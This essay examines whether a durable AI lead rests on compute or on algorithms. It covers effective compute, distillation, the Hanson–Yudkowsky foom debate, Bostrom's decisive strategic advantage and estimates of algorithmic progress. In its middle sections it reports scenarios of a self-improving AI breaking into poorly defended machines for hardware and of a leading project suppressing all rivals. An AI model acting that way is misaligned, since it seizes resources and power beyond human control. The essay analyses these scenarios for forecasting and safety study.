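# Whether a lasting AI lead rests on compute or on algorithms

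## Two kinds of advantage: better methods and more computing power

Companies that develop large artificial intelligence (AI) models compete mainly on their methods and their computing power. Better methods produce a more capable model from the same hardware, while more hardware lets a company train a larger model, run more experiments and serve more customers with the same methods. Either can put a company ahead, but a lead in computing power lasts longer because a rival can learn a method in a conversation and still lack the chips. People who worried that one AI project might pull far ahead of the rest long expected a decisive idea to cause it. As ideas have come to spread quickly among the leading laboratories, attention has moved to chips, electricity and the capital that pays for them.

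### How developers make a model, and what compute measures

A large AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. It is a network of simple processing units with a very long list of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each unit affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides building one into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images or other material. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model, partly with smaller sets of chosen examples and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad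 ones. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they need more chips at this stage.

All of this uses compute, meaning the computing capacity or number of calculations that developers use to develop, train or run AI models. Compute is counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research group's data-centre database, puts the peak rate of Nvidia's H100 processor at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one H100 about 1,600 years and a hundred thousand of them about six days. Real runs take longer because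 chips fall well short of their peak rate.

Developers use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Because the unit compares only peak specifications, two fleets with the same H100e can differ a good deal in how much useful work they do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100e.

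News reports more often give the size of a data centre in gigawatts, which measure how fast a site can draw electricity. Power serves as a proxy for compute because outsiders can estimate it, from permits or from the cooling equipment in satellite images, more easily than they can count chips. Comparisons based on power can mislead because some figures cover only the computing equipment, while others include cooling and other overheads, which add 20 to 40 per cent by Epoch AI's default assumptions. Newer chips also do more computation per watt. OpenAI disclosed about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, the latter enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to 103,000 and about 1.7 million H100e, so computing capacity grew about seventeenfold while power grew between nine-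 and tenfold.

### Algorithmic advantage, compute advantage and effective compute

One laboratory has an algorithmic advantage over another, by a factor of k, if the other would need k times as much training compute to reach the same capability. This follows a convention used in research such as *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which treats one algorithm as twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the compute. The term "algorithmic" here also covers better training data, because better data also reduces the compute that a given capability requires, and most published estimates do not separate the two.

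A compute advantage is the ratio between the compute available to two laboratories at the same moment. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.19 million, which gave OpenAI a compute advantage of roughly 1.5. The median for Google DeepMind was 1.58 million, but the plausible range ran from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so outsiders cannot be sure whether it or OpenAI had more. Available compute includes rented hardware, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. Only part of a laboratory's compute goes into training, because chips that are serving customers cannot train a model at the same time. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development.

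The two advantages combine in a quantity called effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as the gain in compute efficiency multiplied by training compute:

E = A × C

Here C is physical training compute and A is the efficiency of methods and data relative to a baseline. Suppose a large laboratory trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and baseline methods, so A = 1. A small laboratory has half the compute, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but methods twice as efficient, so A = 2. Both have E = 10²⁶, and to a first approximation their models are equally capable.

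Now let the small laboratory's method leak. The large one has A = 2 as well, and its effective compute doubles to 2 × 10²⁶. The small laboratory has lost nothing it possessed: its method works as well as before, and its E is still 10²⁶. It has only lost its position. To restore it, the small laboratory must find another method or buy as much hardware again as it already has. If all methods spread at once, A would be the same everywhere and laboratories would differ in effective compute exactly as they differ in C. (The formula treats A as one number that holds at every scale. Some methods save more the larger the training run, and for those A itself depends on C.)

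Economists call a good rival if one party's use of it precludes another's, and non-rival if it does not. *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* (Romer 1990) illustrates the distinction with two cases from the newspapers of the day. Former employees of the chemical company Du Pont had tried to extort $10 million by threatening to reveal how it made Lycra, and another firm had used illicitly acquired drawings to manufacture General Electric's turbine blades. In both cases, the victim could keep using the information that had been taken. A training method is also non-rival, but a chip is rival, because no other laboratory can use it during the hours that one laboratory does.

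Non-rival goods are also worth more to larger producers. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no second design. If it also doubled the design hours and got a 30-megabyte drive, its total output of storage would triple. Effective compute works the same way. Doubling C doubles E, and doubling both A and C quadruples it. A given idea is therefore worth more to a developer with more hardware to apply it to. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the think tank IAPS, argues that when algorithms become more efficient, developers train larger models as well as training the same models at half the cost, and demand for chips keeps rising.

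### Three tests of whether an advantage lasts

How long an advantage lasts depends partly on whether its holder can keep others from using it, a property economists call excludability. This is separate from rivalry. Software is non-rival, yet encryption or copyright can keep others from using it, and a space in a shopping-centre car park is rival although hardly anyone can reserve it. The first of three tests for a laboratory's lead is therefore whether the laboratory can keep its advantage secret or exclusive. The other two are how long a rival needs to copy it and how much the copying costs.

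Industrial history gives some idea of how hard AI methods may be to copy. The economist Edwin Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, reported on 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators spent about 65 per cent as much as the innovator and took about 70 per cent as long. Patents gave limited protection, and competitors had imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years. But for about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had technical knowledge from long experience with related products that no patent disclosed. Mansfield's figures include the cost of factories and the start of marketing, so they overstate the cost of copying an idea alone. A published AI method is probably much easier to copy than his averages suggest, but an unpublished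 one that depends on many small engineering choices may be closer to the products that cost as much to copy as to invent.

Chips do better on all three tests. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that because hardware is physical, users can be denied access to it, whereas restricting access to data, algorithms or trained models is much harder. Copying a fleet of chips means building another one, which Epoch AI estimates costs around $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. Coming second does not reduce that cost, but nearly all the cost of a design is in producing the first copy.

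One weakness in the case for chips is that a laboratory with exclusive use of its own chips still doesn't control the supply, so a rival with money or credit can order or rent more. SpaceX, whose AI laboratory competes with both Anthropic and Google, rents computing capacity to both. The total stock of chips is also growing fast. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months. A laboratory that stopped buying chips would soon have a smaller share of the total, so a compute advantage lasts only as long as its holder can keep paying for it.

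### Cases that fall on both sides

Several of the things that laboratories compete for do not sort neatly into methods and hardware.

Paid expert data has features of both kinds of advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments for reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI. In the formula, data belongs to A because it lowers the compute needed for a given capability. It is also non-rival, since stealing a copy would leave the original intact. But a laboratory that keeps its data private forces competitors to pay experts to do the same work again, and experts' hours are rival, as chip time is. On the cost test, private data is therefore much more like hardware than like an idea, and it favours whoever has the most capital.

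Training code tuned to one cluster (a set of chips wired together to work as a single machine) is an algorithmic advantage that only a holder of large compute can acquire. Such code splits a training run across many thousands of chips so that fewer of them stand idle. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that improvements of this kind can require very few total operations but many processors to test. Anyone could copy the code, but a laboratory without a comparable cluster could neither have developed it nor get much use from it, so leaks do little to spread the advantage to laboratories with less compute.

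Skilled staff are rival, even though they are not hardware. Romer contrasted a design with a person's ability to add, because the person cannot be in two places at once and training a second person costs as much as training the first. The methods a person knows, however, are not rival. When a researcher changes employers, the old laboratory loses the skill but keeps the methods, and the new one gains the skill and, unless secrecy holds, the methods too. In effective-compute terms, staff count toward A. They are also the main way unpublished know-how of the kind Mansfield described can spread, so they can end an algorithmic advantage as well as create one.

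The outputs of a strong model are the hardest case. Distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. Modern cases also need surprisingly little material. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used them to build 10,750 bilingual examples for further training of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The answers are non-rival, and they raise A for the student's developer, but their quality came largely from the teacher's training compute. Distillation thus lets one laboratory gain some of the benefit of another's chips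 through text.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and neither side offered a measurement. Anthropic argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the technique gives competitors powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost, but that doing it at scale still takes advanced chips. Anthropic has an interest here, because it sells models that are copied and supports chip export controls. A clearer limit is that distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art, according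 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A follower can use it to narrow the gap but needs something else to overtake the leader.

### A lead in months and a decisive lead

Here, a lead means the number of months before a rival matches the leader's present capability. It can be roughly calculated from effective compute. If the leader has k times the rival's effective compute, and the rival's grows by a factor of g each year, the rival catches up to the leader's present level after t years, where gᵗ = k. The lead in months is therefore 12 × log k / log g. When effective compute grows quickly, even a large advantage can amount to a short lead. For example, a leader with twice its rival's effective compute has a six-month lead if the rival's grows fourfold a year, and a lead of less than four months if it grows tenfold.

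A decisive lead is one large enough for its holder to stay ahead of all rivals and prevail over them. The best-known version of the idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage". A lead's length in months does not by itself make it decisive. If leader and rival grow at the same rate, a six-month lead can persist for a decade, during which the rival always has what the leader had half a year before. That lead may be worth a great deal of money without letting the leader prevail over anyone. To become decisive, either the lead must keep growing, or the leader must be able to do something within those months that the rival cannot later undo.

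The question is whether concentrated compute could give one developer the decisive lead that people once expected from a better idea. The core argument that it could is that chips pass the tests of durability that methods tend to fail. However, a well-funded rival can easily buy or rent its own chips, and the results of one laboratory's compute reach the others through distillation and other channels. Much also depends on whether better methods take large amounts of compute to discover. If they do, a compute advantage would produce algorithmic advantages as well, and both terms in E = A × C would grow for the same developer.

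## The expectation that a better idea would decide the race

The fullest early case that insight would decide the race came from a debate between two bloggers in late 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson argued over whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and the transcript of a second, live debate in 2011. "Foom" was their word for the burst of self-improvement.

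### Yudkowsky's argument and its four premises

In the 2011 rematch, Yudkowsky described a small programming team that finds some new deep insights and combines them with published ones. The team then works in private until it has an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He borrowed a phrase for this: "a brain in a box in a basement". The argument that such a team could win rests on four premises:

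1. Only a few key insights separate existing AI from a machine that can improve itself.
2. The project that finds them can keep them from its rivals.
3. The machine needs little hardware.
4. Progress after that point is so fast that a small head start becomes an overwhelming one.

Yudkowsky guessed in 2011 that the number of insights needed was "probably about ten", and he ruled out both one and a thousand. His main evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains have almost the same regions and only about five million years of separate evolution. Chimpanzees nevertheless do no science, so a few design changes seemed able to produce a very large change in ability.

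Yudkowsky had two reasons to think that the insights would stay with their discoverer. The first was secrecy. When Hanson objected that a takeoff lasting two years might give the world a year in which to destroy the AI, Yudkowsky answered that keeping security for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". The second was that improvements would stay local even if nobody hid them. AI programs of the time differed so much in design that nobody could transfer what one had learned to another, and it was easier for the second program to relearn everything from raw data.

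The hardware premise appears most clearly in Yudkowsky's December 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*. He suspected that a well-designed program on a midsize computer cluster could think much faster than a person, since processors ran at two billion cycles a second and neurons fire only about a hundred times. He thought hardware was already far ahead of theory. In this picture the insight comes first and leads to more compute. An AI improving itself slowly on a thousand processors might rent more machines or break into poorly defended ones. Ten thousand times the computing power might speed up its self-improvement only tenfold, but each later improvement to its code would then run on ten thousand times as much hardware.

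For the last premise, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one further neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, the average was 1.0006 and the neutrons doubled every two minutes. With the same average, they would have doubled every tenth of a second if a small share of them had not emerged after a delay. An AI whose improvements each led to more than one further improvement, with little delay between them, would grow in the same explosive way. Yudkowsky thought that a lead of seven days could then grow large enough for the leader to shut down or restrict any competitor.

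Whether a seven-day lead can become a large one depends on how capability grows. If capability y grows exponentially, with dy/dt = my and y = e^(mt), the leader stays ahead of a rival seven days behind by the same ratio, e^(7m). If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio can increase. For example, if dy/dt = y², the leader follows y = 1/(T − t), where T is the date on which the curve would go to infinity, and the rival follows 1/(T + 7 − t). The leader is 1.1 times as capable as the rival 70 days before T, twice as capable seven days before, and eight times as capable one day before. No real system would reach infinity, and the rival could start to catch up once the leader ran into physical limits, so the leader would have to act before then. Yudkowsky refused to commit to any equation because he expected too many jumps and bottlenecks for a formula to capture.

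### Bostrom on the gap between projects

Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014) with the term "decisive strategic advantage." The essay *Decisive Economic Advantage* summarizes this as capabilities so far beyond any competitor's that their holder could prevent others from catching up and permanently shape the future. A project that used such an advantage to suppress all rivals would create what Bostrom called a singleton, a world with a single decision-maker at the top.

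According to Bostrom, whether the leading project gets that far depends on how its head start compares with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, medium if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or longer. Suppose two projects are six months apart. If takeoff lasts three days, the first finishes before the second begins, but if it lasts thirty years, both are in it for nearly the whole period and the second has plenty of time to copy, buy or steal what it lacks.

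Bostrom expected a fast or medium takeoff but did not exclude a slow one. He modelled the speed of improvement as the effort put into improving the system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* explains that he expected effort to jump at a "crossover" point, where the AI itself starts doing most of the work, and resistance probably to fall. The summary sets out this argument step by step but finds it unpersuasive. Bostrom's comparison does not require the head start to come from an idea, however, and six months gained through better hardware would count just as much.

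### The replies from Hanson and Christiano

Hanson replied that useful technology rarely depends on a few insights. His main example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Hanson thought that if any group could have pulled far ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, this one could have, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Engelbart had the key ideas, but effective tools also needed thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

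Hanson applied the same reasoning to minds. He compared a mind to New York, whose advantages over other cities lie in its many particular features and the people already there, so a better street plan laid out in the desert would attract few residents. After the 2011 debate, he argued that an AI's power would come mostly from "vast mental content and computational resources", with general design adding little. He also remarked in passing that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, which describes the following decade better than most of the debate does.

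Yudkowsky and Hanson both thought the outcome depended heavily on whether improvements spread. Yudkowsky argued that the country with the most knowledge does not pull ever further ahead because knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia at about 3, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Chimpanzees could not catch up with humans this way, because human genetic improvements never entered their gene pool. He expected AI projects to resemble the separate species. But he conceded that open-source chess programs had sped up progress by sharing improvements, and said that this and Hanson's arguments had moved him somewhat toward thinking a shared takeoff was possible.

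Hanson wrongly expected the first human-level AIs to be emulations of scanned human brains, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain scanning. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took up the case for gradual progress without relying on that forecast. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He concluded that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any world-changing AI first, and that this version will already have transformed the economy and military power. Whoever then makes the last improvement will face rivals who are nearly as well equipped. Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff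 would therefore mean far faster growth than any in history.

He also had an answer to the chimpanzee argument. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could make their descendants much better at both. AI developers are always trying to improve these abilities, so they would probably find the same gains earlier and in smaller steps. This seems to weaken Yudkowsky's best evidence, although the answer works only if there are intermediate steps for developers to find. When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in 2021, they still disagreed mainly about what the world would look like before superintelligence arrived.

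Continuous progress does not by itself rule out one project gaining a decisive lead. Kokotajlo (2019) argued this from historical analogies in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, but criticism, especially from Christiano, soon led him to promise a substantially improved version.

### What happened to the ideas behind language models

The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, is the strongest candidate for a decisive idea since 2008. It lets a model process the words of a passage in parallel while learning which words are relevant to each other. Google researchers introduced it in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, regards the Transformer, together with the right settings for training it, as the one very large improvement in the core learning algorithm, which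 gives some support to the premise of few insights. But Byrnes also lists training on human feedback, methods for handling long texts, better data and continual hardware-specific engineering, all of which look more like Hanson's many small improvements. And most of the information in a trained Transformer comes from an enormous body of human writing, which is very close to what Hanson meant by content.

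The secrecy premise was weak from the start, because companies published their ideas. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the Transformer, a design Google had published a year earlier, and released it in June 2018. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training compute. DeepMind published a correction in March 2022, showing that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. So each company built on the other's published work, and Google's invention of the Transformer didn't stop OpenAI from overtaking it. This history shows that companies chose to publish, but it is weak evidence about whether they could have kept their ideas secret.

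GPT-4 is a better test of that. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 and withheld its size, design, data, training method and training compute, citing competition as well as safety. Google announced Gemini Ultra almost nine months later, on 6 December 2023, and opened it to the public on 8 February 2024. Google reported a score of 90.0 per cent on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, against 86.4 for GPT-4, but Gemini Ultra's score drew on 32 reasoned answers to each question. In the simpler format that OpenAI had used, it scored 83.7. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, almost a year after GPT-4, and it scored 86.8 per cent in the simpler format.

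OpenAI's lead in March 2023 was therefore somewhere between nine and twelve months, depending on the comparison. Counting from release may understate the lead, since OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, but rivals also held back finished models for testing. Withholding the recipe kept competitors out for much less than the two years Yudkowsky had thought feasible. Rivals reproduced OpenAI's later reasoning models even faster. GPT-4's example doesn't show how long a truly new idea would stay secret, because outsiders don't know whether GPT-4 contained one. It may have relied mostly on published methods, carried out well on a very large scale.

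Yudkowsky's technical reason for expecting improvements to stay local has also weakened. Differently built programs cannot easily exchange their internal representations, as he argued, but distillation avoids the problem by training one model on text that another has produced. Laboratories have also converged on variants of the Transformer, much as Hanson expected a maturing industry to settle on common standards.

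Of the four premises, the one about hardware has fared worst. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, prediction error falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. Since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, ten times as much compute cuts the error by only about 11 per cent. Those reductions brought large gains in ability, so laboratories kept paying for them, and the first two companies to match GPT-4 were Google and a start-up backed by billions of dollars from Amazon and Google. Yudkowsky had allowed for this in a footnote, where he wrote that having the smartest researchers would matter most if algorithmic advantages were large compared with hardware, and having the most access to computing resources would matter most if hardware advantages were larger. For language models so far, the second case looks closer to the truth.

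This history is hardly a test of the premise that progress will be very fast. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments concern what happens once an AI does most of the work of improving AI, and GPT-4 did nothing of the kind. By Bostrom's comparison, a nine-month lead would have been ample if a takeoff lasting a few weeks had begun in March 2023. The fact that rivals caught up with GPT-4 is good evidence against a lasting monopoly on methods, but much weaker evidence against a short lead becoming decisive later.

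### Byrnes's low-compute scenario

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, defends a version of the original view that the record of language models does not refute. He set it out in a 2025 essay, "Brain in a box in a basement", whose title comes from the old debate. Shapira reports in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* that Byrnes expects language models to level off before they become truly dangerous. In his view, the danger would come from a later kind of AI that learns more like a brain, through a form of reinforcement learning in which one part of the system chooses actions and another judges how well things are going.

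Byrnes expects that this later AI, unlike language models, would not depend on training data for its abilities. He also expects that, if efficiently built, it would need very little compute to go from knowing nothing to general intelligence. Researchers could then test ideas quickly, one after another, without waiting for a large cluster. In the 2025 essay he guessed that getting from the new approach's first impressive result to superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. If he is right, all four premises would hold again. A small group could make the discovery, keep it among a few people, run it on hardware that many organisations already own, and move too fast for others to respond.

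Byrnes's reading of recent history supports the speed of this scenario. He argues that when people try to do something in machine learning, they rapidly get close to the most efficient way of doing it with the data and hardware they have. If he is correct, a new kind of AI would not spend long in an inefficient early form. The opposing school holds that thousands of person-years of small improvements always remain, which would slow down any newcomer. Byrnes calls the analogy with recent history weak evidence either way and says he is no expert on training language models.

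The main support for his hardware estimate is the human brain, which learns from far less text than a language model and runs on about 20 watts. This shows that efficient learning is physically possible, but not that anyone is close to finding the method or that the first working version would be efficient. Low hardware requirements would also help rivals. Any rival that learned the method could reproduce the result on its own machines within days, and no stock of chips would protect the leader. A decisive lead would therefore depend almost entirely on secrecy and on how much the leader could do before the idea got out.

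## How much algorithms have improved, and why the gains depend on scale

Most published estimates put algorithmic progress in language models at severalfold a year, so a developer could match last year's model with a fraction of the compute. Controlled experiments on small models show much less progress. Researchers have proposed two main explanations for the difference. The most important methods may save more compute in larger training runs, or much of the apparent progress in algorithms may actually come from better data. The two explanations lead to different answers about how much a laboratory with few chips can gain from good ideas.

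### Estimates of the yearly rate

The most cited estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who collected results for 231 models published up to 2023. They started from a scaling law and assumed that better methods act like extra parameters (weights) and extra training text, at a rate that compounds each year. They then calculated which rate best fitted the results. They found that the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

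Continuing that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives about a 22,000-fold gain, a figure that later papers usually quote for 2012 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it contributed more than better methods did. The authors were wary of their own figure because nothing in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain. Like most such estimates, theirs counts better data as algorithmic progress.

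In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei guessed that algorithms were improving by about 4× a year. He wrote that leading companies regularly find many small improvements worth about 1.2×, some worth 2×, and occasionally one worth 10×. His guess updates a 2020 estimate of 1.68×, which he noted left out hardware and efficiency, so the 4× may include savings unrelated to algorithms.

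Other studies use test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability score and fits a statistical model to it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) relates compute to the length of the tasks that models can complete. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) measured how quickly the compute needed to reach each of several capability levels fell. He got 16× or 60× a year, depending on how he averaged the levels. In February 2026, Ho reviewed this literature in Epoch AI's newsletter and gave a best guess of 10× a year, but indicated that he was unsure of the figure.

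| Source | Basis | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Prediction error, pre-training only | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks completed | 3.5× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Amodei | Informal guess | 4× | None given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scores | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%) |
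| Ho, for Epoch AI | Judgement, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |
| Scher | Judgement, from falling compute at fixed capability | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |

For comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the training compute of the largest models at about 5× a year.

All of these estimates rest on data from few models, because developers rarely disclose their training compute and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. With so few models, tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability can give absurd results. As Ho points out, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

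A more basic problem is that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 study treats all laboratories in a given year as having equally good methods. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the study attributes gains from the methods to the data and underestimates progress. If they use less data, it overestimates progress.

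Whitfill found some evidence that the 2024 study overestimates the rate of progress. In experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, error falls with the amount of data with an exponent of about 0.37, but the study's exponent is only about 0.04. With a smaller exponent, it takes more extra data to match a year's improvement, so the study may overstate the yearly growth rate about ninefold. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, compute requirements would halve every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill calls this a first pass, because the exponents could differ for other reasons. In his simulations, where true progress was 45 per cent a year, the estimation method returned 16.5 per cent when better algorithms tended to be used with more data and 93 per cent when they tended to be used with less.

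Ho called the criticism potentially devastating but still thinks several-fold algorithmic progress a year is likely, partly because different approaches give similar estimates. He also cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU. That comparison implies progress of 2× to 5× a year. The uncertainty matters a good deal for forecasts. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI systems doing AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips, and attributed 45 per cent of his uncertainty about the answer to the rate of algorithmic progress.

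The higher estimates are also hard to reconcile with how model designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were released almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are broadly alike.

### What small experiments found

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They began with ablations on a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, removing or replacing one component and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. That factor is the component's compute-equivalent gain. A newer activation function, the rule that sets each unit's output, gave 1.17×, a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×,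 and a better procedure for adjusting the weights gave 1.67×. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving the normalisation steps that keep a network's signals within a stable range.

The gains from separate changes also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Multiplying the gains from each change predicts a total of 21.7×, but the measured total was only 7.9×. They suggest that removing a part from a modern design hurts performance more than lacking that part did in an older design built around other parts.

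Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, including mixture-of-experts, a design that runs only a few of a model's sub-networks for each piece of text. The researchers added other studies' estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into units. This brought the total to about 76×, or about 1/290 of the gain they were looking for.

They then tested whether the gains grow with scale by training Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. No model can predict text perfectly, so they treated 1.9 of the error as irreducible and studied the rest. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to get the reducible error down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to get it down to 2.5. Removing the refinements made to the Transformer since 2017 hardly changed how quickly error fell with compute, so those refinements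 seem to be worth a roughly constant factor in compute at any scale.

The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, a method whose compute-equivalent gain grows as developers use more compute. Gundlach and colleagues identify one other, DeepMind's 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. The old and new rules give similar results for models of the size OpenAI used to work out the old one, but the results differ more as models get larger. This part of the analysis is a calculation that assumes developers followed each rule in turn.

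Extrapolating to a 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the switch to the Transformer at 352× and DeepMind's correction at 3.7×. Everything else they counted came to 2.6×. The product is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year since 2012, which leaves a gap of only 6.5× to the earlier estimate. Because the gains multiply, the authors compare logarithms, and on that basis the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total. (Some commentaries still quote a total of more than 20,000× from an earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated to larger training runs.)

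### Why a method can be worth more at larger scale

Suppose that with compute C an old method reaches a reducible error of a·C^(−α) and a new method reaches b·C^(−β). Let β be larger than α, so that the new method's error falls faster as compute grows. Let C′ be the compute that the new method needs to match what the old one achieves with C. Then:

b·C′^(−β) = a·C^(−α)

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β)

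The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two amounts of compute:

C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and the new method would save the same factor of compute at every scale. When β is larger, the saving grows with C.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted scaling exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, and nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. Cutting the reducible error from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 27 times as much compute with a Transformer and about 98 times as much with an LSTM, so the advantage should grow about 3.6-fold. This roughly matches the increase they reported, from 7.9 to 29.

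Suppose that a leader has ten times a rival's compute and that both use the same architecture. The rival would need ten times its present compute to match the leader, whether both use LSTMs or Transformers, but the leader's advantage in error is larger with Transformers. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 14 per cent with LSTMs and by about 19 per cent with Transformers. With LSTMs, the leader would need about 24 times the rival's compute for a 19 per cent cut. The lead in months is the same with either architecture, because it depends on how long the rival takes to increase its effective compute tenfold. During those months, however, the rival's model is further behind the leader's if both use Transformers.

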